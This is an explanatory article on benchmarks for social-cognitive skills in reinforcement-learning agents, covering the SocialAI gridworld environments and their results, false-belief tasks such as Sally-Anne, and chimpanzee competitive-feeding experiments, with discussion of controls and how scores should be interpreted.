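# Benchmarks for social-cognitive skills in reinforcement-learning agents: what they test and how they are classified

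## What a social test for a learning agent consists of

Benchmarks for social-cognitive skills are sets of small simulated worlds in which an agent should be able to succeed only by interacting well with others. The agent might have to work out which of two guides is lying, follow another character's gaze, or share a food supply with strangers. Researchers use these worlds to test whether artificial agents acquire abilities that children develop in their first years, and borrow many of the situations from psychologists who study children and animals.

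A social test for a learning agent consists of an environment, the agent, one or more partners and a scoring rule. Designers mostly agree on how to combine these parts, but they disagree about whether a good score shows a social skill.

### One episode in a gridworld

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, without being shown the right move. It acts, the world changes, and sometimes it receives a reward. The learning algorithm makes the actions that led to the reward more likely in future. The agent's policy is its current way of choosing actions, formally a probability for each action given what it has observed.

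Social tests usually take place in a gridworld, a simulated room of square cells in which everything happens one step at a time. Many research groups build theirs with Minigrid, an open-source library that Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Minigrid & Miniworld*. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2021) used it for a set of social tests in *SocialAI*.

Suppose an agent is in a room of eight by eight cells with four doors. One door is the right exit, and another character in the room knows which. At each step the agent observes the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. Four integers per cell encode the type of object there, its colour, its state and the direction it faces, so the agent receives 196 numbers, plus the text of anything a nearby character has said. It then chooses an action. Minigrid offers seven (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop,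 toggle, done), and SocialAI adds speech, which the agent assembles from a template and a noun, such as "Where is" and "the exit". The environment then advances one step, and the cycle repeats until the agent solves the task, makes a mistake that ends the episode, or runs out of time.

Reward comes only with success. If the agent succeeds at step $t$ and the limit is $t_{max}$ steps, it earns

$$r = 1 - 0.9 \cdot \frac{t}{t_{max}}$$

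With a limit of 100 steps, an agent earns 0.82 for leaving at step 20, 0.1 for leaving at the last step, and nothing for failing. Asking the right question earns nothing by itself. An untrained agent moves and speaks more or less at random, so it has to stumble on a complete solution before it has anything to learn from. Low scores are therefore also ambiguous, because an agent that could have learned about its partner may fail a social test if it never finds the solution.

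Researchers usually report the success rate, the share of episodes that the agent solves. Kovač and colleagues measured it on a fixed set of 500 test rooms after 30 million steps of training, which at 100 steps per episode means at least 300,000 episodes. They repeated each training run 16 times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so it affects things like the agent's initial settings and the order of rooms it meets. Separate runs can produce agents that behave differently. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained many agents of one design, and some came to explore mazes by following the wall on their right, others the wall on their left. A success rate from a single run is therefore weak evidence about a training method.

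The standard training method in these studies is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy and adjusting the policy to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. In each round, it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, because large changes based on one batch often ruin the policy.

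### The Sally-Anne task

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to predict behaviour. Its best-known test is a false-belief task, a puppet play that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised for children in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) adapted it in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* to test their prediction that autistic children have trouble attributing beliefs to others.

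In the Sally-Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look. The right answer is the basket, but the child knows the marble is in the box, so answering correctly requires keeping Sally's outdated belief separate from the facts. If Anne had not moved the marble, the child could have answered correctly just by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally. Sally's false belief makes the correct answer differ from the marble's actual location, and designers of later social tests have tried to copy this feature.

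The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, describe these questions as a guard against lucky answers. They also help explain wrong answers to the belief question, since a child who misses them has probably lost track of the story.

The task may still be hard for reasons unrelated to minds. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik introduced a version in which Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in its original place before Anne moves it, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* explains that this version is just as difficult but doesn't involve anyone's thoughts. A child who passes it and fails the original version seems to have a problem specifically with beliefs. Zaitchik's version is a control condition,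 a variant that shows what success depends on by removing the social element or some superficial cue.

In 2018 Rabinowitz and colleagues rebuilt the task in a gridworld. An agent that prefers a blue object sees it, but must first walk to a marked cell. When it arrives, the objects in the grid may swap places. The agent sees only the five-by-five block of cells around it, so it misses a swap more than two cells away and tends to head back to the old spot. A separate neural network, the observer, sees the whole grid and must predict the agent's next move. It predicted that the agent would change course after a visible swap and carry on as before after an invisible one. The test used this prediction in place of a direct question about the agent's beliefs, much as psychologists infer an infant's expectations from where the infant looks.

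The observer made these predictions even when its training contained no swaps, so it had not simply memorised how agents react to them. But it would have predicted much the same if it had learned a cruder rule, that agents respond to what is near them and ignore what is far away. These results make it hard to tell whether such a rule amounts to understanding false belief or merely produces the same predictions in this maze.

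### Scripts, trained agents and people

The observer in that experiment only watches. Tests for reinforcement-learning agents more often have the learner interact with a partner, and the choice of partner determines much of what the test can show.

Scripted partners, characters that follow fixed rules and do not learn, require the least computation. Kovač and colleagues chose them in order to study complicated social situations in reasonable computing time. The designer also knows exactly what a scripted partner has seen and whether it will lie, because the script specifies both. Kovač and colleagues also argue that a partner is fundamentally different from an object, since it can have changing knowledge, intentions and moods. This argument is convincing for people but less so for scripts, because a learner may find it hard to distinguish a character who gives directions only after a greeting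 from a lock that opens to a spoken code.

A trained partner is an agent that has learned by reinforcement. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, used such partners because designing each new test world by hand takes about as much work as designing a computer game. One agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, so a new set of partners turns a familiar world into a new test. However, the designer loses some control, and can observe what a trained partner does but has no script that explains why.

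Human partners matter most in the end, and Leibo and colleagues note that the strangers an agent must cope with "may well be human". But humans are far too slow for training. At one step per second, a single run of 30 million steps would take a person 347 days without sleep, and Kovač and colleagues made 16 runs per condition. People are more practical at test time, or as a comparison group. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, planned their gridworld tasks so that a human subject could take them with similar inputs and controls.

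### Why a score is not yet a skill

According to Leslie (2000), the fundamental problem of theory of mind is that nobody can see, hear or feel a mental state, so a child has to work out what others think from what they do. Anyone who tests a learning agent has a similar problem, because skills can't be observed directly either. The experimenter observes how the agent does on a task, which is a particular situation with a condition for success. From that, the experimenter infers a skill, which is a capacity that would explain success in that situation and in others like it.

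Researchers can look inside an artificial agent in ways they cannot with a child, but the benefit is limited. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained their maze-running agents to report where they took each object to be. These reports were derived from the network's internal state but did not affect the agents' movements, so the evidence about what the agents would do still came from their behaviour.

An invented example shows how the inference can fail. A room holds two boxes, one containing an apple, and a scripted partner who always looks at the box with the apple. The designer wants to test gaze following but accidentally places the partner beside the full box in 90% of rooms and beside the empty one in the rest. An agent that ignores the partner's gaze and walks to the box nearer the partner will succeed 90% of the time. Testing it in more rooms from the same generator would not reveal that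 it ignores gaze. If the designer puts the partner halfway between the boxes, this agent's success rate falls to 50%, which is chance, while an agent that follows gaze does as well as before.

Animal researchers know this problem from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually reading its trainer's involuntary body language, which is an impressive social skill in itself. Michelson and colleagues conclude that doing well on a task does not necessarily show any specific skill, and they do not expect any test to establish that an agent "has ToM".

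Even when a test has no hidden cue, its scores need a baseline for comparison. Kovač and colleagues trained a version of their agent that received no information from its partners. In two environments with four doors, this control agent found the right door in about a quarter of episodes, as expected from guessing. The ordinary PPO agent, which could see and hear the partners, also scored 25%. Its failure to beat the control is evidence that it had no social skill, although its score alone might have suggested a little.

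That result is from 2021. Agents have improved a lot since then, but their scores are still hard to interpret. In an experiment in *Mind or Message?* (2026), an agent read a transcript and had to say what mattered most to the partner in it. The experiment used each transcript twice and changed only the agent's private table of points. The agent was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched the partner's and 51.6% of the time when they were the reverse. An agent that relied on the transcript would have given the same answer both times, so at least part of the higher score came from agents attributing their own preferences to the partner. On a benchmark where partners happen to share the agent's priorities, these answers would be scored as theory of mind.

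### Three starting points

Designers choose different starting points for these tests. Kovač and colleagues start from a list of skills, drawn from developmental psychology and related fields, and build environments that should require them. Michelson and colleagues start from published experiments on children and animals and translate them into gridworld tasks, keeping as many of the original control conditions as they can. Leibo and colleagues start from a wide range of social situations, such as sharing a food supply that a careless group can exhaust, and measure how trained agents perform in them with unfamiliar partners.

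The three approaches differ on whether a test can isolate a particular skill. A designer who starts from a list of skills has to assume that it can, at least roughly, because otherwise the labels on the environments mean little. Michelson and colleagues prefer to supply many variants of a task and leave the interpretation of each result open to debate. Melting Pot can largely avoid the issue because its main score is the average reward of the agents under test, whatever abilities produced it.

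They also differ in how much they emphasise transfer, meaning success on a task that differs from the training tasks in a stated way. Leibo and colleagues treat transfer as the purpose of testing, and they report weaknesses that training scores alone do not reveal. The skills-first researchers have moved towards this view. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) call generalisation tests crucial for distinguishing rules of thumb from robust social ability.

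Social tests also differ in the form of response they require. In the Sally-Anne task, the subject answers a question about Sally, whereas an agent with a gridworld partner usually has to act. Michelson and colleagues think that the distinction between observing and taking part is often unclear and that many tests could count as either. Some recent designers require the agent to act. In MOSAIC, the benchmark in *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), one agent knows which of two boxes holds a reward and has to help or mislead another agent by influencing its beliefs.

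Benchmarks differ in the skills they list. Kovač and colleagues (2021) include imitation and role learning among their core skills, while Michelson and colleagues sort their tasks mainly by what the subject must reason about, such as preferences, perception, knowledge or deception. Two benchmarks can therefore use the same name for different demands, or different names for the same one. This matters most when estimating how much of each skill an agent has from its scores on many tasks, because the estimate depends on having named the skills correctly.

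## Starting from a list of skills: the SocialAI environments

In 2021, learning agents that handled language mostly either carried out instructions such as "go to the red door" or moved through a building to answer a question about it. Kovač and colleagues, at the French research institute Inria and at Microsoft Research, thought both tasks left out most of what makes an interaction social. They listed the missing skills, built six small gridworlds to match the list, and added a seventh that mixes the other six.

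### The case for naming the skills first

A list of skills helps designers notice what they have left out. For example, an agent that answers questions about a building always hears the question, looks around, and then speaks. It never has to choose between asking and looking to find something out, and its score doesn't show that this choice is untested. A designer who starts from a description of how children interact is more likely to notice the gap.

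Small environments also make it practical to cover many skills. Kovač and colleagues compare their work with a 2020 project by Josh Abramson and others, in which agents and human players shared a simulated 3D playroom. The playroom was much richer than a gridworld, but it took so much work that the project covered only instructions and questions. The final SocialAI experiments consisted of 480 training runs and took about 20,000 CPU hours and 5,000 GPU hours.

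The best argument for starting from a list of skills is probably that it makes failures easier to diagnose. A designer who has said in advance which skill should make a room hard can remove the need for it and train the agent again. If the score jumps, the agent probably lacked that skill. When an agent does badly in a large simulated village, its designers have much less evidence about why.

In the 2024 journal version of the project, Kovač and colleagues add an analogy between social inference and object tracking. Psychologists study how people keep track of several moving objects at once, an ability that helps them drive. AI researchers adopted object tracking as a goal, although a self-driving car might manage without it or do it in a way no human does. Kovač and colleagues want AI researchers to adopt social inference as a goal too, for example working out what someone wants you to think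 when they point at a cupboard. This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it also implies that an agent might solve a social task without the skill that people use for it.

### Vygotsky, Bruner and Tomasello

The list draws on three psychologists. Lev Vygotsky, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, held that many higher mental abilities appear first between people and only later within one person. For instance, children learn to count out loud with an adult's help and later count silently on their own. Kovač and colleagues contrast him with Jean Piaget, who described the child as a little scientist experimenting alone. They think most research on reinforcement learning follows Piaget by default, because it puts a single agent among objects and lets it experiment.

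The SocialAI environments draw on Jerome Bruner's idea of the pragmatic frame, a recurring pattern that structures an interaction. In one example, a parent and child look at a picture book. The parent points and says "Look, it's a dog", then turns the page and says "Look, it's a cat". Only one part of the pattern, called the slot, changes. A child who knows the pattern can tell which part of the sentence is the new word.

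*SocialAI 0.1* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the project, uses Michael Tomasello's idea that people learn about a partner's role by playing their own. Tomasello compares the social abilities of children and great apes. In a game of catch, for example, someone who has only ever caught the ball already has a good idea of how to throw it.

All three psychologists put other people at the centre of learning, which fits the project's claim that partners differ in kind from objects. Kovač and colleagues explain this claim through affordances, the actions that a thing makes possible. For example, a flat floor can be walked on, while a person can be asked for directions. They infer that training agents to deal with partners probably requires "drastically different methods", such as a different network design.

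Kovač and colleagues made their claim more cautious within a few months. In version 0.1, they wrote that scripted characters, like humans, can have complex and changing moods and knowledge. In version 1.0, they made the claim about social agents such as humans, and described scripts as a way to simulate such agents. The later wording is easier to defend, since even one of the more elaborate scripted characters, in the DiverseExit environment, remembers only how the agent first addressed it.

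### The 2021 list

Version 1.0 has three headings. The first, intertwined multimodality, is the ability to combine sight, movement and speech in an order that the agent has to work out as it goes. To question someone, an agent has to find them, walk over, speak and listen, and depending on the answer, it may then have to look for something else. This seems to be more a precondition for many social skills than a social skill itself, because a robot repairing an engine while consulting a talking manual would need it too.

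The text divides the second heading, theory of mind, into three parts. The agent should infer what others intend, including whether they are trustworthy. It should understand that beliefs, including its own, can be false. It should also be able to imitate others, either by copying their movements or by reaching the same result in its own way. Kovač and colleagues give the example of watching someone cut onions and then cutting onions oneself. Their table of skills by environment also has a row for joint attention, which they do not define.

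The third heading is pragmatic frames, and it has the most parts:

- learning a frame through interaction, without a programmer supplying it
- recognising a teaching frame and picking out what is in its slot
- learning the whole frame, including the partner's role, from playing one role
- telling many frames apart, and reusing or renegotiating them in new situations
- noticing when the frame changes, as when two people playing football start to chat

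No environment in version 1.0 covers the last part, because none changes its frame during an episode. An agent also cannot negotiate a new frame with a partner whose script is fixed. Kovač and colleagues list frames negotiated between partners as a future improvement.

### How the list changed

The group revised the list twice. The SocialAI School, which appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and in a journal in October 2024, reorganises it almost completely.

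| Skill or topic | Version 0.1 (2021) | Version 1.0 (2021) | SocialAI School (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining sight, movement and speech | Intertwined multimodality | Intertwined multimodality | Not listed |
| False belief | Theory of mind | Theory of mind | Not listed |
| Self-awareness | Theory of mind | Not listed | Left out, as "sense of self" |
| Imitation | Theory of mind | Theory of mind | Cultural learning |
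| Learning the partner's role | Social games | Pragmatic frames | Cultural learning |
| Patterns of interaction | Social games | Pragmatic frames | Formats |
| Joint attention | Not listed | In the table only | Social cognition |
| Inferring what others see | Not listed | Not listed separately | Social cognition |
| Pointing and first words | Not listed | Not listed | Communication |
| Scaffolding | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

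Kovač and colleagues did not explain their first revision. In version 0.1, they described social games as closely related to Bruner's frames and to the language games of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In version 1.0, they kept nearly the same definition but switched to Bruner's vocabulary, so mostly the name changed. They also dropped self-awareness, the capacity to take oneself as an object of thought, which TalkItOut, the only environment in version 0.1, had not tested.

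Kovač and colleagues give more reasons for the second revision in the preprint. They say they chose Tomasello's theory because it is systematic, covers a broad range of abilities and rests on clearly defined experiments. In that theory, children begin to share a goal with a partner while keeping separate roles at about nine months, and begin to think as members of a group with norms and conventions at about three years. The researchers concentrate on the abilities that develop up to about nine months because they think AI research should tackle these before the more complex ones of three-year-olds.

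This choice of age may also explain why the researchers dropped false belief. Tomasello places the ability to reconcile conflicting views of the same facts at the later stage, so a list that stops at nine months has no obvious place for it. The researchers do not give this reason, but they do say that false belief is only a small part of social intelligence. They leave out the sense of self, morality and fairness because the field is too large to cover. They do not explain why they dropped intertwined multimodality, although their agents still see, move and speak.

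Scaffolding is an odd addition to a list of skills because it is something the teacher does. Bruner used the term for the help that an adult gives a child and gradually withdraws. Its inclusion makes more sense given the project's new purpose. Kovač and colleagues say they "do not aim to create a benchmark" and present the School as a tool for building experiments, so the new list is partly a list of research topics.

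Some of these changes would affect what a score means. An agent's copying of its partner would have counted as evidence of theory of mind in 2021 and of cultural learning in 2023. The later classification seems better to me, because an agent can copy a movement without any idea of why its partner made it.

### The environments

Unless a rule says otherwise, the characters and objects start each episode in random places.

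In **Dance**, a character says "Look at me!", performs three steps and then says "Now repeat my moves". Each step is a turn to the left, a turn to the right or a move forward, and half of the steps come with one of four phrases. The agent has 20 time steps to reproduce the whole sequence and can try more than once. The intended skills are imitation and recognising a teaching frame whose slot is filled by the dance.

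**ShowMe** also involves a demonstration, but the agent has to copy a goal. The room has a locked door and three switches, one of which opens it. When the agent makes eye contact, the other character says "Look at me", presses the right switch and leaves. The door then locks again. A pressed switch looks the same as an unpressed one, so the agent has to watch where the character goes. The agent must press the right switch on its first try, and it earns nothing if it leaves before the other character does.

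The character in **DiverseExit** knows which of four doors is the right one, but will only tell an agent that asks in the right way. There are twelve types of character, and each requires its own combination of wording, distance, eye contact or its absence, and in some cases a poke. If the agent's first attempt is wrong, it receives no directions for the rest of the episode. The environment is meant to test whether an agent can handle many frames and match them to partners. However, the agent's observations include the character's type, so it could choose how to ask using only a table with twelve entries.

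In **Help**, a wall of lava separates an Exiter and a Helper. The Exiter has to leave through one of two locked doors, and the Helper has to press the switch that unlocks the chosen door. The episode fails if both switches are pressed. The agent trains only as the Exiter, with a scripted Helper that goes to the switch for the door nearest the agent and waits for eye contact before pressing it. Kovač and colleagues then test the agent as the Helper to see whether it has learned the whole interaction or only its own part.

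In **CoinThief**, a thief appears next to the agent and shouts "Freeze! Give me all your coins!" The room contains six coins, and the agent has to name exactly the number that the thief can see. The agent can turn on the spot but must not step forward. The thief looks first towards the agent and then to the left or right, and sees a five-by-five block of cells, compared with the agent's seven-by-seven. The researchers class this as a false-belief task because the thief is wrong about the total. However, the agent only needs to work out what the thief sees, and the right answer would be the same if the thief knew there were more coins.

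In the sixth environment, **TalkItOut**, one of two guides lies about the exit. **SocialEnv** places the agent in one of the six environments at random, so the agent must also recognise which one it is in. For example, three characters, one of them a wizard, would indicate TalkItOut.

### The 2021 results

Kovač and colleagues compared the standard PPO agent, the control agent that could not perceive its partners, and a PPO agent with an exploration bonus, which is an extra reward for encountering something new. They ran each agent 16 times per environment, for 30 million steps each time.

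The bonus depends on how often the agent has already met the same thing in the current episode. In the form that Kovač and colleagues give in the 2023 preprint, the bonus for hearing a phrase is

$$r_{bonus} = T \tanh\left(\frac{C}{(N+1)^M}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has already heard it and $T$, $C$ and $M$ are constants. In 2021 they set $M$ to 50, so a repeated phrase earned practically nothing. They used this version in TalkItOut and DiverseExit, where characters speak only when spoken to, so it rewarded the agent for getting an answer. In the other environments the bonus was for seeing new things.

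| Environment | PPO | PPO with bonus | PPO without sight or sound of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| TalkItOut | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| Dance | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| CoinThief | 45% | 47% | 38% |
| DiverseExit | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| ShowMe | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Help (untrained role) | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| SocialEnv | 6% | 8% | Not tested |

The researchers conclude that all the agents essentially fail to learn, which is clearly right in most environments. An agent that ignored the dancer and silently made three random moves would have a 1 in 216 chance of matching the dance at each attempt, and it has time for several, so a 3% success rate is little evidence of learning.

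CoinThief is a partial exception. The agent that could not perceive the thief still gave the right number 38% of the time, so most of the standard agent's 45% could be achieved without observing the thief. But the seven-point gap is probably real. A Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a t of about 3.4, which would be unusual if the two agents were equally good. The standard agent therefore seems to have learned a little from the thief.

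Scores are even lower in SocialEnv, which mixes the six environments, than in the separate environments. The standard agent averages 18% across the separate environments, three times its SocialEnv score. In SocialEnv, it had to divide the same 30 million steps among six tasks and choose from a larger set of phrases, so the drop does not necessarily reflect trouble recognising social situations.

### CoinThief with marked coins

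To find out why the agents did badly in CoinThief, Kovač and colleagues trained them on an easier version. In the agent's observations, the coins that the thief could see were marked with a different code from the other coins, so the agent could count the marked coins and ignore the thief. The standard agent rose from 45% to 81%, and the agent with the bonus from 47% to 75%.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a social demand held the agents back. Rewards were plentiful, so the result can't be explained by agents rarely finding them by chance. An agent that calls out random numbers is right about one time in seven in either version, and because episodes lasted at most 20 steps, each run contained at least 1.5 million of them.

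However, the marks removed more than one difficulty. In the original version, the agent has to learn the shape of the thief's view, remember the two directions the thief looked, and count the coins in both areas without counting any twice. A rotating security camera would pose the same problem, so a camera version of CoinThief could serve as a control, much like Zaitchik's photograph task. Without that control, the result shows that agents had trouble working out which cells were in view, but not whether it mattered that the view belonged to someone.

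Other experiments suggest that this kind of inference is difficult but possible for such agents. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, agents learned by reinforcement to pass simple tests of perspective taking based on experiments with chimpanzees. In the SocialAI School, Kovač and colleagues rewarded an agent for eating an apple while its partner was not looking. The agent did better than one that could not perceive the partner, but worse than one that had no partner to avoid.

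### Help in the other role

In Help, the agents learned the Exiter's role almost perfectly in under two million steps. When Kovač and colleagues switched them to the Helper's role without further training, the agents succeeded at most 15% of the time. These successes were mostly accidental, because the agents still behaved like Exiters and sometimes pressed a switch only because PPO picks its actions partly at random.

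Rare reward cannot directly explain this failure, since the agents had mastered the role they trained in. The researchers say that the agents learned only their own side of the interaction and did not understand that they shared a goal with their partner. That describes the behaviour fairly, but a simpler gap in experience could also account for it. The agents had trained on the side with the doors, so they had never pressed the switches across the lava or been rewarded for learning what the switches did. A person in the same position would do better partly because people already know about switches.

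One could separate the two explanations by first letting an agent practise with the switches alone and then making it the Helper. If it still failed, unfamiliarity with the switches could not explain the failure. The researchers call the result unsurprising, and their later work on role reversal includes a control group that practises the task without a partner.

### Social difficulty or rare reward

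For the other environments, the rival explanation is much stronger. In ShowMe, for example, every agent scored zero. An agent that had learned to make eye contact, wait for the other character to leave, press a switch and walk out, but had learned nothing from the demonstration, would pick the right switch a third of the time and score about 33%. The agents therefore never mastered the routine around the demonstration, and their scores are very little evidence of whether they could have imitated the character's goal.

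In DiverseExit the problem is slightly different, because an agent can succeed a quarter of the time without the partner, by walking to any door. If it then learns the right greeting for one of the twelve partner types and follows the directions it gets, its success rate rises only to about 31%, since the greeting fails with the other eleven. Asking also takes time, which reduces the reward. PPO improves a policy in small steps, and here the first steps towards social behaviour add very little reward.

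Experiments by Kovač and colleagues show how much exploration can matter. When they removed the lying guide from TalkItOut, the standard agent still chose doors at random and succeeded 25% of the time. The same agent with a bonus for hearing new phrases reached 99.6%. It was evidently capable of questioning a partner and using the answer, but did not learn to do so without the bonus. The bonus did not help when the liar was present, so that version of the environment poses some further difficulty.

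The SocialAI School provides similar evidence. In one task, the agent had to say "Help, please" while making eye contact before its partner would give hints. Kovač and colleagues report that an agent without an exploration bonus failed to learn this, while one with a bonus succeeded in 97.9% of episodes. They also found that an agent without a bonus could learn it if it first practised on a mixture that included easier versions. They acknowledge that simple exploration bonuses may be an important reason for the remaining failures.

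These results weaken Kovač and colleagues' 2021 conclusion that agents need better architectures to behave well in social settings. The agents in the School had nearly the same network design as those of 2021, but they went from failing to succeeding when given an extra reward or an easier start. A new architecture might still help with CoinThief or with the lying guide, where finding the reward was not the whole problem.

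They also don't directly test the claim about partners and objects. A direct test would pair each environment with a version in which an object follows the same rules as the character. DiverseExit, for example, could have twelve models of ticket machine, each of which gives directions only after the right sequence of inputs. If agents learned to use the machines but not to question the characters, with the same rewards and the same chances of finding them, the difference would have to come from how the partner appears or behaves. If they failed equally at both, the cause would be the length and variety of the sequences, and the 2021 scores would be weak evidence about social skill.

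## Starting from experiments on children and animals

Anyone who invents a social test also has to invent controls for it, but psychologists and biologists already have many, mostly because critics kept proposing simpler explanations for their results. Michelson and colleagues give an example from the ecologist James Gould, who in the 1980s carried foraging honeybees to a boat with flowers in the middle of a lake. The foragers flew home and danced to show the way, but no other bees went. When Gould moved the boat close to the far shore, other bees did come. The hive seemed to have disbelieved the first report, but the other bees could also have stayed away because the first foragers smelled of lake water. To test this, the experimenters moved the whole hive to a field and set up flower stations in the same relative positions. The foragers danced about equally for both stations, but the other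 bees still preferred the one where the shore would have been.

A researcher who rebuilds a published experiment gets its controls, the rival explanations, and results from children or animals to compare with an agent's. CoinThief had no earlier experiments to draw on, so nobody had built the camera version it needed. The Sally-Anne task has had Zaitchik's photograph version since 1990, and researchers still find new uses for it. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) looked for the attention heads that a model's answers depend on. These are the parts of a language model that carry information from one word to another. The same heads mattered whether the story contained a mistaken person or an outdated photograph. Sahin suggests that the models detect any mismatch between a representation and reality, and *Language Models Solve a Classic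 Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Without the photograph version, researchers could easily have concluded that these heads were specialized for understanding minds.

### A review of 21 tasks

Michelson and colleagues reviewed 21 such tasks in 2021 as candidates for a set of gridworlds and sorted them by what the subject has to reason about.

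| Group | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 2 | An experimenter tastes two foods, smiles at one and grimaces at the other, then asks the child for food |
| Perception | 2 | A child sees one side of a card and says what a person on the other side sees |
| Intent | 4 | An experimenter marks one box on purpose and another by accident, and the subject has to choose the first |
| Knowledge | 4 | Two people point to different containers, but only one of them was there when the food went in |
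| Belief | 3 | The Sally-Anne task, and a variant in which Sally wants to avoid the object |
| Deception | 4 | A child helps a friendly seal to a reward and keeps it from a thieving wolf, by locking a box or by lying |
| Other | 2 | A chimpanzee learns one half of a joint task with a human partner, and then the two swap roles |

They left out tasks about emotions or non-literal language, because neither is easy to represent in a gridworld. They kept several tasks that psychologists present as stories, since an agent can watch the story's events happen.

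In their review, Michelson and colleagues ask which tasks ordinary learning methods can solve, whether success on some tasks predicts success on others, and whether the tasks that are hard for children and animals are also hard for agents. They do not expect to certify even something as narrow as an ability to infer another agent's preferences. They also suggest arranging the tasks by dependency, to see whether practice on simple ones speeds up learning on harder ones. This is a sensible way to avoid arguing about definitions, but it gives someone who wants to know whether an agent understands its partner only a table of passes and failures, with no agreed way to interpret it.

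### Competitive feeding

The group then built one of the 21 tasks, competitive feeding, in detail. *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?* (2018) had already recommended this task for artificial agents. The Sally-Anne task depends on language and general mental control, whereas competitive feeding gives the subject the simple goal of getting food.

A dominant chimpanzee takes nearly all the food it can see and reach. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues showed that subordinates often get food that only they can see. In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello then asked whether a subordinate also takes account of what a rival saw earlier.

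They put the two animals in cages on either side of a middle room that contained two cloth bags. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit behind one of the bags, where the dominant could not see it from her door. The subordinate always watched this through a gap under her own door, and she could also see whether the dominant's door was open. There were four conditions:

- **Uninformed:** the dominant's door was closed while the fruit went in.
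- **Control for uninformed:** the dominant watched.
- **Misinformed:** the dominant watched the fruit go behind one bag, but her door was closed when the experimenter moved it to the other.
- **Control for misinformed:** the dominant watched both steps.

The experimenters then closed the dominant's door in every condition and opened it only when the subordinate's hand touched the floor of the middle room. The subordinate therefore had to decide without seeing what her rival was doing. In occasional extra trials, the fruit lay in the open and both animals started together, so that subordinates would not learn to expect a head start.

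Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings of 16 trials each. They got more fruit when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching controls. The published test statistics imply that eight of the nine did better in each comparison and that the ninth did equally well. In a second experiment, the dominant always watched the hiding, but the experimenters sometimes replaced her during a 90-second delay with another dominant who had not seen it. Seven of eight subordinates got more fruit against the newcomer, and the eighth did equally well against both. These results are meant to show that chimpanzees remember which individual has seen what, and use this to predict who will go where.

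Hare and colleagues considered several alternative explanations. Learning during the experiment is unlikely, because the results did not change from session to session. Timidity in the dominants does not seem to explain the subordinates' behavior either, because dominants stayed back about as often in the experimental trials (11%) as in the controls (7.6%). A dominant who watched the hiding might have glared and frightened the subordinate away from the fruit, but that would explain only the uninformed condition, because in the misinformed condition the dominant had also watched the fruit being hidden.

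In a third experiment, the dominant had seen the final position of only one of two pieces of fruit, but subordinates showed no preference for the other piece. Hare and colleagues suggest that what a dominant had seen made little difference because dominants had begun to follow the subordinate to whichever bag she chose, which they did in 34% of trials. This is plausible, but the third experiment was also the only one that required a choice between two pieces. The successes all come from trials in which the subordinate could only go or stay.

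### The objection from simple rules

Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued in 2007 that competitive-feeding experiments cannot detect theory of mind at all. As Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues summarise the argument in *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind*, Penn and Povinelli describe theory of mind as a function, $f_{ToM}$, which takes what the subject perceives and returns an estimate of what someone else thinks. They argue that only behaviour the subject could not have produced without this function counts as evidence for it.

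A subordinate could do well in both successful experiments by following a rule about behaviour, which is to leave the fruit alone if the rival now behind the door was facing the fruit when it reached its current place. The rule requires a good memory and an ability to tell individuals apart, but no idea that the rival knows anything. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk make the point more generally in *Chimpanzee minds*. They suggest that humans and chimpanzees can both reason about behaviour, and that humans also explain it in terms of mental states. On that view, the two species would act alike in many experiments, so similar behaviour can't show that chimpanzees think about minds.

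Hare and colleagues are closer to this position than the title of their paper suggests. They propose that a chimpanzee may think back to the hiding and act as if her rival were looking at the scene now, without understanding that others can hold false beliefs. In a 2008 review, Call and Tomasello likewise concluded that chimpanzees understand others' goals, perception and knowledge, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

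Later experiments ruled out some simpler explanations. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) had chimpanzees take turns with a competitor at choosing from three buckets, two of which held food. The competitor had seen only one of the two pieces go in. When the competitor had already chosen, out of the subject's sight, subjects avoided the bucket that the competitor had seen filled. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, this rules out the explanation that subordinates avoid any food that a dominant has looked at. The chimpanzees could still have been following a rule such as "rivals take food that they were facing".

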